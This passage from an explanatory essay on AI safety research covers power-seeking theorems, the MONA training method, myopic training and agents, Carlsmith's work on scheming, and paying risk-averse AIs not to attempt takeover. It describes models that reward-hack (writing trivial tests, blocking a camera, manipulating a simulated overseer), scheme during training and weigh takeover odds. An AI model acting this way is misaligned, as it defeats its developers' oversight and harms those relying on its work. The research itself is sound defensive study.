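Their theorems don't require random rewards. For any reward function, they consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Under average reward, only the places where the agent can end up matter, and under most reassignments the best policy ends up somewhere other than a given terminal state. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would tend to avoid being shut down. For discount factors below 1, they prove a similar tendency only when the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, step for step. The hallway example doesn't meet this condition, because the rooms are one step further away than the off state. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal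 policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources.

A low γ doesn't rule out power-seeking either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted optimal policies might accumulate short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal ones might accumulate long-term power.

The main objection is that trained networks are not optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that their theorems require the agent to observe the full state, which most real tasks don't allow. They expect the main conclusions to carry over because RL researchers are trying to make learned policies closer to optimal. The theorems also count every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards with a purpose. The results therefore give a reason to be wary of long horizons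 as training improves, but they can't be used to predict what any particular network will do.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to train with a very short horizon without losing useful long-term behaviour.

The MONA paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters the user in one reply. In multi-step hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high return through at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient on their own, such as covering a sensor and then collecting the reward. MONA targets only the multi-step kind.

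Ordinary RL chooses each action to maximise the expected return from that step on. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds a second reward for the current step, so the agent chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The instant reward $r^I$ is the reward the environment gives for the current step. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a hand-written rule, a trained reward model or another AI system. In the cleaning example, neither fetching the machine nor covering the sensor brings any instant reward. An overseer can see why fetching the machine helps and approves of it, but sees no reason to approve of covering the sensor, even without suspecting a trick.

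Many developers already reward individual steps, a practice called process supervision, but they usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards. Developers who use MONA instead split each recorded episode into one-step episodes before updating the policy, so a later reward never reinforces an earlier action. In the language-model experiments, a step is a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, so the optimisation is short-sighted between responses but not within them.

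Approval can, in principle, completely replace long-horizon credit. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the full task. For the same reason, the taxi with accurate values for its final state upgraded immediately even though it planned only one step ahead. If the approval instead equals the future reward that some expert would earn from the next state, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the policy MONA finds does at least as well as the expert from every state. An agent trained this way can therefore surpass the expert, which an agent that only imitates the expert can't do.

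### Which later rewards the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if the graph has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the objective.

In ordinary RL, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. Every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the rewards for the current step count. The theorem is that the agent then has a control incentive over the state its action immediately affects, the instant reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

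The agent no longer has an incentive to set up situations in which later approvals are easy to win, but it still has one to influence the current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that a bad step will turn out well.

The theorem describes what the training objective rewards. It doesn't guarantee how a trained network will behave, partly because short-sighted training can still produce a network that thinks long-term.

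### Writing tests and then passing them

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on a programming problem in two steps. It wrote ten test cases, then a program, which the trainers scored by the share of those tests it passed. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not told to judge how well they covered the problem. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Farquhar and colleagues also told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that RL would otherwise have had little to improve.

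Both methods used exactly the same rewards. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and lead to a program that passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and lead to a program that passes all of them:

| Tests | First-step reward | Second-step reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary RL reinforces trivial tests because their sum is higher. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, so it reinforces thorough ones.

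Over ten training runs per method, ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on good-quality held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both models had tried the hack during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

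In a 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA favours thorough tests over trivial ones. A trivial test can be correct, and if it scored as well as a thorough one, the first-step rewards in the table would be equal. MONA would then favour neither, and the outcome would depend on what the model already tends to write. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that a human rater would do the same. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can work when the overseer has a vague sense of quality, but not that it works when the overseer rates honest and dishonest first steps equally.

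A second two-step task asked a model to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. Despite a monitor, the model's decisions depended on nationality when it was trained with ordinary RL, but not when it was trained with MONA.

### A gridworld with an adjustable horizon

Training language models over many steps is expensive, so the researchers studied longer horizons in a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in.

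Under ordinary RL, the hack always gives a higher return if there is time for it, because the second box adds 1 and even 50 extra steps would subtract only 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues set the approval equal to the future reward of a policy that pushes in one box and never hacks. They varied the number of steps $M$ over which the agent optimised. For each decision, the agent added the approval to the total reward over the next $M$ steps. MONA is the case $M = 1$, and $M = 50$ is ordinary RL.

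With accurate approval, the agent did what the designer wanted at $M = 1$. As $M$ grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and eventually from all of them. In versions of the environment where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could optimise over a longer horizon before it started to hack.

They also added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, while hacking began at about the same horizon as before. The range of horizons at which the agent was both safe and competent shrank but didn't disappear. Lindner told Filan that this range might run from about five steps to 15, and that noise did much less harm than he had expected. He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer who is consistently wrong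 about the same kind of step could do more damage.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval. This fits the method's design, which uses a short horizon for safety and approval for competence.

Short-sighted training could also work just by steering the agent's exploration away from the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took a neural network that already hacked every time and trained it further with MONA. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed.

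Unlike a low discount factor, a fixed limit of $M$ steps gives no direct weight to rewards beyond it, however large they are. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is 44 steps away still counts for about 1, so a large enough reward can justify a long preparation. Under a fixed limit, rewards beyond $M$ steps can still have an indirect effect if $M$ is above 1, because the agent's next few actions affect the score of the current one, and those actions are trained on rewards slightly further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues say the result is hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising over the whole episode.

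A longer horizon doesn't always bring the agent closer to the best policy for the whole task. In their counterexample, the agent chooses once between two routes. The upper one pays 1, −10 and 100, and the lower one pays −1, 10 and −100:

| Steps counted | Upper route | Lower route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | upper |

A short-sighted agent could take the first step of a long hack because that step happens to earn a high reward on its own. The rest of the hack could then fall within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, they could not prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks.

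### Why hacking returns with simulated outcomes

An overseer might want to judge a step by its consequences. In the loan task, the researchers tried this by letting a frozen model, which received no further training, finish the task after the agent's first step. They used the reward the frozen model earned as the approval for that step. The agent could no longer gain by influencing its own later decisions, but it could gain by influencing the frozen model's. It quickly learned to do so, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

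The failure occurs because the simulation adds a path to the causal diagram. The path runs from the action, through the simulated later states and their reward, to the approval, which is part of the agent's objective. This gives the agent an incentive to control what happens later in the simulation. If the simulation is accurate, whatever works there also works in the real task.

The gridworld approval also came from another policy's future reward, but it caused no hacking. That policy never exploited a blocked camera, so blocking the camera brought no approval. In the loan task, however, the frozen model could be led into completing the hack.

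Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer judges how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Excludes steps whose use the overseer can't see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
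| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary RL |
| The agent finishes the real task | The same as ordinary RL |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main language-model experiments.

However, an overseer who thinks about the future is also, in a sense, simulating it. Filan raised this with an example he attributes to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well. The overseer approves without noticing that the book will sell because it is effective propaganda. Filan argued that the danger comes from an overseer who knows a moderate amount, enough to correctly predict a good-looking result but not the bad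 way in which the agent will reach it. An overseer who foresees nothing won't reward the first step of a hack, and one who foresees everything will reject it.

Lindner accepted that approval of this kind would reward a hack. He thought the combination was unlikely when a person works through a plan in their head, and more likely with a prediction market. MONA's experiments didn't test this judgement about how people evaluate plans, because they didn't include human overseers.

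### Costs and limits

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, a program could recognise each test input and return the expected output without solving the problem. The trainers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs. Smaller steps give the model fewer opportunities for such hacks, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner's rule is to use the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. For a very capable system that step might be short, and nobody knows its length in advance.

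MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer can recognise. The standard example is "Move 37" in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the loss might be smaller, because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would help measure how much performance MONA gives up, which the published results can't do. In the coding task, for example, MONA had the better true performance because the measured reward was so flawed.

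In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems. They assumed that developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did serious damage, so they suggested better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. In that case, ordinary RL against the monitor may teach the model to avoid detection rather than avoid the behaviour. According to Lindner, training chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, since developers usually optimise one response at a time. The method would make more difference for agents that work on a task for hours.

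The evidence still comes from artificial tasks built to make hacking easy to study. Another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary RL to produce collusion, but the agents ended up bidding to their limits under both ordinary RL and MONA, so MONA had no stable hack to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them.

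*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the gridworld results from the public code and confirmed the contrast between MONA and ordinary RL. It then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. Hacking didn't return in this pilot, but the agents weren't optimised well enough to do the task reliably, so the result is little evidence about whether stronger agents would hack. The reproduction doesn't cover the language-model experiments, which outside researchers can't repeat exactly because Google DeepMind hasn't published all the details of its training procedure.

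## Whether a short training horizon produces a short-sighted agent

A training process is myopic if it reinforces each action only by immediate or near-term reward. An agent is myopic if it picks actions without regard for what happens later. An engineer can check whether the training process is myopic by reading the training code, but whether the agent is myopic depends on what the network has learned. MONA's theorem about incentives concerns only the training process.

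### Approval that stands in for the future

In MONA, approval takes the place of later rewards. It is also possible to turn approval back into rewards. Suppose an overseer gives action $a$ in state $s$ an approval score $M(s,a)$. Whatever the scores are, the reward function

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

makes the same policy optimal under ordinary discounted training. This is the Bellman equation for the best action values, rearranged to give the reward. If the overseer of the taxi uses the best discounted values at γ = 0.9 as approval scores, the formula gives:

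| State and action | Approval | Best approval in the next state | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, work | 17.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Town, drive | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Airport, work | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Airport, drive | 16.2 | 18 | 0 |

The last column contains the taxi's original average rewards. Training at γ = 0 on the approval scores and training at γ = 0.9 on the rewards both send the taxi to the airport. In a larger task, a network may learn to predict the scores by working out where each action leads, which is long-term planning. Critics of myopic training therefore see no reason to expect it to produce a myopic agent, and defenders mostly agree.

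The critics also object that the overseer has to foresee what each step is for, whereas in ordinary RL a trainer can wait for the reply to an email before rewarding the agent that sent it. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to be a target for manipulation, they may also be too vague for it to approve making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it.

The defenders reply that small errors do less damage in approval than in reward. Suppose a reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 1 per step in some state. At γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth 100, and still about 60 from 50 steps away, so the mistake affects behaviour far from that state. If an overseer mistakenly adds 1 to the approval of one action in that state, only the choice in that state changes. A simulated racing boat once learned to go in circles instead of finishing its race, and a person judging each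 steering action would probably not have approved of the circling.

This reply is strong when the overseer's errors are independent. It fails in cases like Filan's propaganda book, where one mistaken belief about the outcome raises approval of every step towards it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. It is easier to believe they can when the overseer understands the task better than the agent does.

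### An agent that plays against its own past

A myopic algorithm can produce far-sighted behaviour even when the feedback contains no forecast of the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they will later see. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away exists in the environment, and Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, however much training it had.

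Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above one half and defect if γ = 0. The agent can't see its previous action, and its policy is just the probability of defecting. The designer wants the agent to defect, because an agent that defects is ignoring the future as intended.

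With an ordinary policy-gradient method at γ = 0, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, judged by their reward on the last step. The learners still used γ = 0, but they often learned to cooperate when the population was large and $T$ was small.

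One of the two explanations Krueger and colleagues propose is that the outer loop compares learners over more than one step, so it can select a learner that benefits from its own earlier cooperation. To test this, they replaced the outer loop with one that maximised the sum of rewards over $T$ steps, and cooperation appeared only when $T$ was above 1.

That can't explain why population-based training produced cooperation even at $T = 1$. Their second explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its situation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago. Suppose five learners cooperate, earning 0 each, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. Two steps after the switch, both defectors also defected on the previous step, so they earn −0.5, less than the cooperators. If no other learning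 takes place, selection then removes them within a few steps.

A policy with one parameter can't plan or care about anything, so the test shows that selection alone can produce far-sighted behaviour without a far-sighted agent. It doesn't show how often such selection produces goals in a large network.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

Plain Q-learning at γ = 0 also cooperated in some runs. It estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. If each action came after cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Whenever defecting looks better, the agent defects for a while, gets −0.5 per step and lowers its estimate for defecting again.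 The two estimates can stay close together, with the agent cooperating most of the time.

This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and it persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it happened only when they gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The result is a counterexample to the claim that γ = 0 guarantees myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

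### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each one acts in a situation another learner left behind. A learner that cooperates helps its successor instead of itself, so the outer loop is less likely to select it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. With Q-learning, no run settled on cooperating most of the time.

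Context swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared at the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% and less below. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because copies of the environment drift apart, and the best recommendations then differ between them.

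The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it provides no evidence of how strongly real recommendations do so. Its contribution is to compare training methods on the same users with the same measure of accuracy.

### Researchers as an outer loop

People who tune a training run also select among learners. Suppose a team trains a reminder app at γ = 0 with 32 different settings and keeps the version whose users walk most after six months. Each version is trained only on immediate reward, but the team is selecting for a long-term effect. The team may want this, but if it chose γ = 0 to stop the app from influencing its users' later behaviour, selecting this way partly defeats that purpose.

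In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a longer report on AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith counts such experimentation as an outer loop. He expects its pressure to be so much weaker than gradient descent's that it can be ignored when estimating the risk from such systems. The arithmetic supports this for a single round of tuning, since choosing one version out of 32 amounts to five yes-or-no decisions, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter many times. But the pressure adds up over repeated rounds, especially if each starts from the last winner.

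Judging versions by a short-term measure doesn't fully remove the pressure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outer loop used only the reward on the last step, but that reward depended on the same learner's earlier actions. To avoid this, a team has to compare the versions on users whom no version has influenced.

### Cooperation across time without a reward for it

An agent with a strictly short-term goal might also act for the future because of how it reasons. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger discuss agents that maximise the reward for the current episode. They hope such an agent wouldn't deceive its trainers, because deception usually gives up reward now for something later. They illustrate the choice with a button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, which a short-sighted agent should press.

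The agent may notice that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining looks better by 9 even though the agent gives no weight to the next episode. This reasoning, called superrationality, relies on the same correlation as the second mechanism in Krueger's experiment, except that here the agent itself draws the inference.

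An agent's uncertainty about its position in time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button instead reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that assigns probability $p$ to being past that step expects $1 - 10p$ from pressing the button, so it doesn't press it when $p$ is above 10%. An AI system that can't tell training from deployment faces a comparable calculation.

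These cases make it hard to define a myopic agent as one with a discount factor of zero. Xu and Hubinger write that nobody has said precisely what myopic cognition is. They suggest looking for a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an agent never cooperates with copies of itself and never doubts which step it is at. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, is close to such a theory. But an agent that follows it would have reason to rewrite itself, because agents with other decision theories do better in some situations.

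Even a good definition of myopia wouldn't guarantee safety. An agent could have the short-term goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some short-term goal, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it is myopic.

The effect of a short horizon depends on how the agent is trained. A policy-gradient method compares the rewards that follow an action within the episode. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent gave, today's gets 11 by taking or 10 by giving; otherwise it gets 1 or 0. Taking always yields 1 more, so Carlsmith expects training to favour it, though he is unsure of the details. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same point about agents that seek reward, if training includes similar dilemmas. After training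 stops, no updates correct an agent that starts to reason differently.

### Where an episode really ends

An action's consequences can affect training even after what a designer calls an episode has ended, so Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit a designer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the time after an action during which its consequences can affect the training updates. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after training ends can change the network.

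A short training horizon often produces a short-sighted agent, but not always. A designer might regard each next-word prediction of a language model as a separate episode. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the calculations at one position also feed into the predictions at later positions. Training therefore adjusts the earlier calculations to reduce errors on later words, which rewards some preparation for those words.

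Carlsmith's incentivized episode does not include outcomes that an overseer only predicts. If an overseer approves a plan for the results it should produce in a year, the episode is still short by his definition, even though the overseer may be teaching the agent to pursue a goal a year away.

### Goals that reach past the episode

*Scheming AIs* (2023), the full report, treats goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode as a requirement for scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a network might acquire them:

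- A goal doesn't need a time limit to earn reward. "Get gold coins" and "get gold coins within ten minutes" can lead to the same behaviour in a ten-minute episode, and the limit is something extra to learn.
- A network may measure time in tokens or simulation steps. A budget of 100 clicks has no fixed length in days once the agent works in the real world.
- An agent may begin with loosely connected habits and later settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants.
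- A long-term goal could give an agent a reason to score well in training, so that its trainers leave the goal alone. Gradient descent might then strengthen the goal because it raises the score.

He doubts that gradient descent could easily produce the last kind. Gradient descent makes small changes to the parameters, each of which has to improve the reward. Slightly lengthening the horizon of a short-term goal may not improve the reward if the agent still has no use for a high score.

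The main counterargument is that training never directly pushes an agent to care about events after the episode, and penalises it when such concern lowers its reward. Given five minutes for a maths problem, an agent that spends them writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve it gets a low score. Trainers can also create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering an agent fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the agent understands that it is in training. Once it understands, an agent that wants coins forever might turn down the offer to avoid being changed.

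These arguments don't yield a probability. The penalty applies only where the short-term and long-term goals lead to different behaviour, and ordinary training may contain few such cases.

If an episode lasts a month, training directly rewards planning a month ahead, and even an agent that cares only about its reward has reason to seize control of the reward process if doing so increases its reward within the month. Carlsmith thinks that training on long episodes makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the agent practises reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that part of this is an intuition he can't justify. Training on month-long episodes still doesn't directly reward an agent for caring about the next century.

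He sees a separate risk in using short episodes to teach long-term goals. A company can't wait a year for every training signal, so it may reward actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit. Its evaluators may not be able to tell an agent that wants lawful profit from one that would accept serious harm to others, because both look good over the short period the evaluators can observe.

Developers already want AI systems to have some concern for the distant future. Carlsmith gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Like MONA's developers, he argues that an agent that cares only about immediate approval can still serve long-term aims, as long as a person can tell good steps from bad ones.

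### How far ahead language models plan

Experiments on language models can measure how much a network's internal state reveals about its later output. Researchers usually do this by training a probe, a small model that tries to predict something from the network's internal activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a probe could predict likely tokens four positions ahead in GPT-2, an early language model, though only from some layers. It also describes a probe that found the best moves up to three half-moves ahead in a chess network. In both cases the probe's designer fixed the distance, so neither result measures how far ahead the network can plan.

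How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's calculations before its answer share with its internal states later in the answer. The shared information fell quickly after the first token on text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed level or rose on a task of finding a path through a graph. The same general kind of training can therefore lead a model to prepare a short or long way ahead, depending on what the data require.

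*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict tokens up to eight positions ahead in written step-by-step reasoning. For the next two tokens, the correct one was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time. Accuracy declined for later tokens, except on tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. Regular patterns are easier to predict even without planning, so these exceptions are weak evidence of foresight.

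All this concerns a model's ability to prepare for later tokens, not its goals. A model that foresees only two tokens can still write out a five-year plan and then follow what it wrote, and a model that prepares its whole answer in advance may have no goals for what happens after the answer.

### What time preferences they show

A more direct approach is to offer a model a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes this method, which comes from behavioural economics. The method assumes that the model values a reward $r$ after a delay $t$ at $\lambda(t)\,r$ and picks the option with the higher value. If the model chooses 10 now over 15 in a month, then it values a reward a month away at less than two thirds of the same reward now. With geometric discounting, it would value a reward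 a year away at less than 1% of the same reward now.

Fitting a discount factor to a model's choices is meaningful only if the choices follow a pattern. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the amounts and delays of money rewards and estimated how often each model chose to wait. A model that discounts should wait more often when the extra payment is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. A single discount factor fitted to their answers would therefore not show whether they are short-sighted or patient.

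Where the answers do look human, the model may be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model chose between a shrinking early payment and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it knew the answer, the model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated when a typical impatient person would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but this one is consistent with training on a lot of text about such experiments.

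Choices about hypothetical money are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would give up reward in training for an effect after the episode. A researcher could test whether the training horizon matters by training otherwise identical models on short and long episodes and then offering both groups that trade, as in Carlsmith's example with the coins. A difference between the groups would be evidence that the horizon had shaped their goals. If neither group accepted the trade, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test could refuse for long-term reasons.

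## Training AI agents to be risk-averse about resources

Training may give an AI system long-term goals that nobody intended, so developers may want a safeguard that works whatever those goals are. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI agents to value each extra dollar, or each extra hour of computing, much less than the one before. An agent with unintended goals would then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize far more, so its developers could pay it to cooperate.

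The agent may want money only as a means to another goal. Thornley and MacAskill use the example of an AI that wants resources to make paperclips. If it is risk-neutral about resources and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, only an offer of more than half the universe would stop it from trying, and it might not believe such an offer.

### What a gamble is worth

They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

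$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here $x$ is the change in the agent's resources, in dollars, and α sets the strength of its risk aversion. The agent values a gamble $X$ as highly as a certain payment of

$$\text{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big],$$

which is the entropic risk measure applied to money instead of return. For a 50% chance of $100 at α = 0.01 per dollar, the expectation is $0.5e^{-1} + 0.5 = 0.684$, so the gamble is worth $38. An unlimited prize makes the exponential zero, so a chance $q$ of unlimited resources is worth only $-100\ln(1-q)$ dollars:

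| Gamble, with nothing otherwise | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $38 |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | $69 |
| 50% chance of unlimited resources | $69 |
| 90% chance of unlimited resources | $230 |
| 99% chance of unlimited resources | $461 |

These figures are for payments the agent is sure to get. If it expects its developers to keep their promise with probability $p$, and expects a takeover to succeed with probability $q$, it cooperates for any payment above

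$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}, \qquad \text{provided that } p > q.$$

With $q$ at 50%, the payment has to exceed $81 if $p$ is 90%, $179 if it is 60% and $393 if it is 51%. If $p$ is 50% or less, no payment is enough.

Thornley and MacAskill use the 51% case and round the payment up to $394. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, this payment is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens per second, that wage is roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charged for their best models in 2026.

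The calculation assumes that the AI follows the formula closely, and that a failed takeover or a broken promise leaves it with nothing rather than a loss. If a failed takeover also cost the AI $100 it already had, a 50% chance of unlimited resources would be worth −$31 to it, and it would not rebel even if it were paid nothing. The total payment also depends on whether copies of the AI care about each other's money. If they don't, the developers have to pay each copy.

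The value of α doesn't have to be exact. At α = 0.000001, the required payment rises to about $3.9 million, or $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be affordable for superintelligent labour. But a very high α can lead the AI to choose a small theft that is likely to succeed over a less certain but much larger payment for cooperating. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates at α = 0.01 but steals if α is above about 0.07.

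### Why constant absolute risk aversion

A CARA agent maximises expected utility over all outcomes, and is cautious only because it gets so little utility from money beyond the first few hundred dollars. CVaR is unsuitable here because it leaves out the best outcomes and averages only a chosen share of the worst. Suppose an agent uses CVaR to choose between a 51% chance of $394 and a takeover with a 50% chance of yielding unlimited resources. If the share is the worst 40% of outcomes, both options pay nothing, so the agent is indifferent. If it is the worst 60%, the takeover's average includes some unlimited outcomes, so the agent prefers it to any fixed payment. The agent prefers the chance of $394 only if the share is between 49% and 50%.

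Risk-averse training also usually concerns the reward rather than anything the agent owns. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, aims to raise a model's reward on the hardest prompts. A model trained this way could have any attitude to its own resources.

Thornley and MacAskill give four reasons for choosing constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over other forms of risk aversion. One is that CARA utility has an upper limit, so no prize, however large, can outweigh every other consideration.

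Second, the agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices, just as reward already collected doesn't affect choices under the entropic risk measure. By contrast, an agent with logarithmic utility takes a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100 when it has $10, but gambles when it has $100, so it would become more willing to gamble as its wages accumulated.

Third, trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing what the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts money held by other copies of itself as its own.

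Fourth, Thornley and MacAskill expect a CARA agent to have little reason to change its preferences on reflection. Its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it doesn't become more willing to gamble when a bet is repeated. For example, it would take a sure $4,000 over 100 independent coin flips that each pay $100 on heads, even though the flips pay $5,000 on average and less than $4,000 under 2% of the time. Thornley and MacAskill concede that CARA preferences seem unwise to people, but argue that a sophisticated AI would find no inconsistency in them and that many copies of it would have no reason to agree to gamble together.

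### From small prizes to astronomical ones

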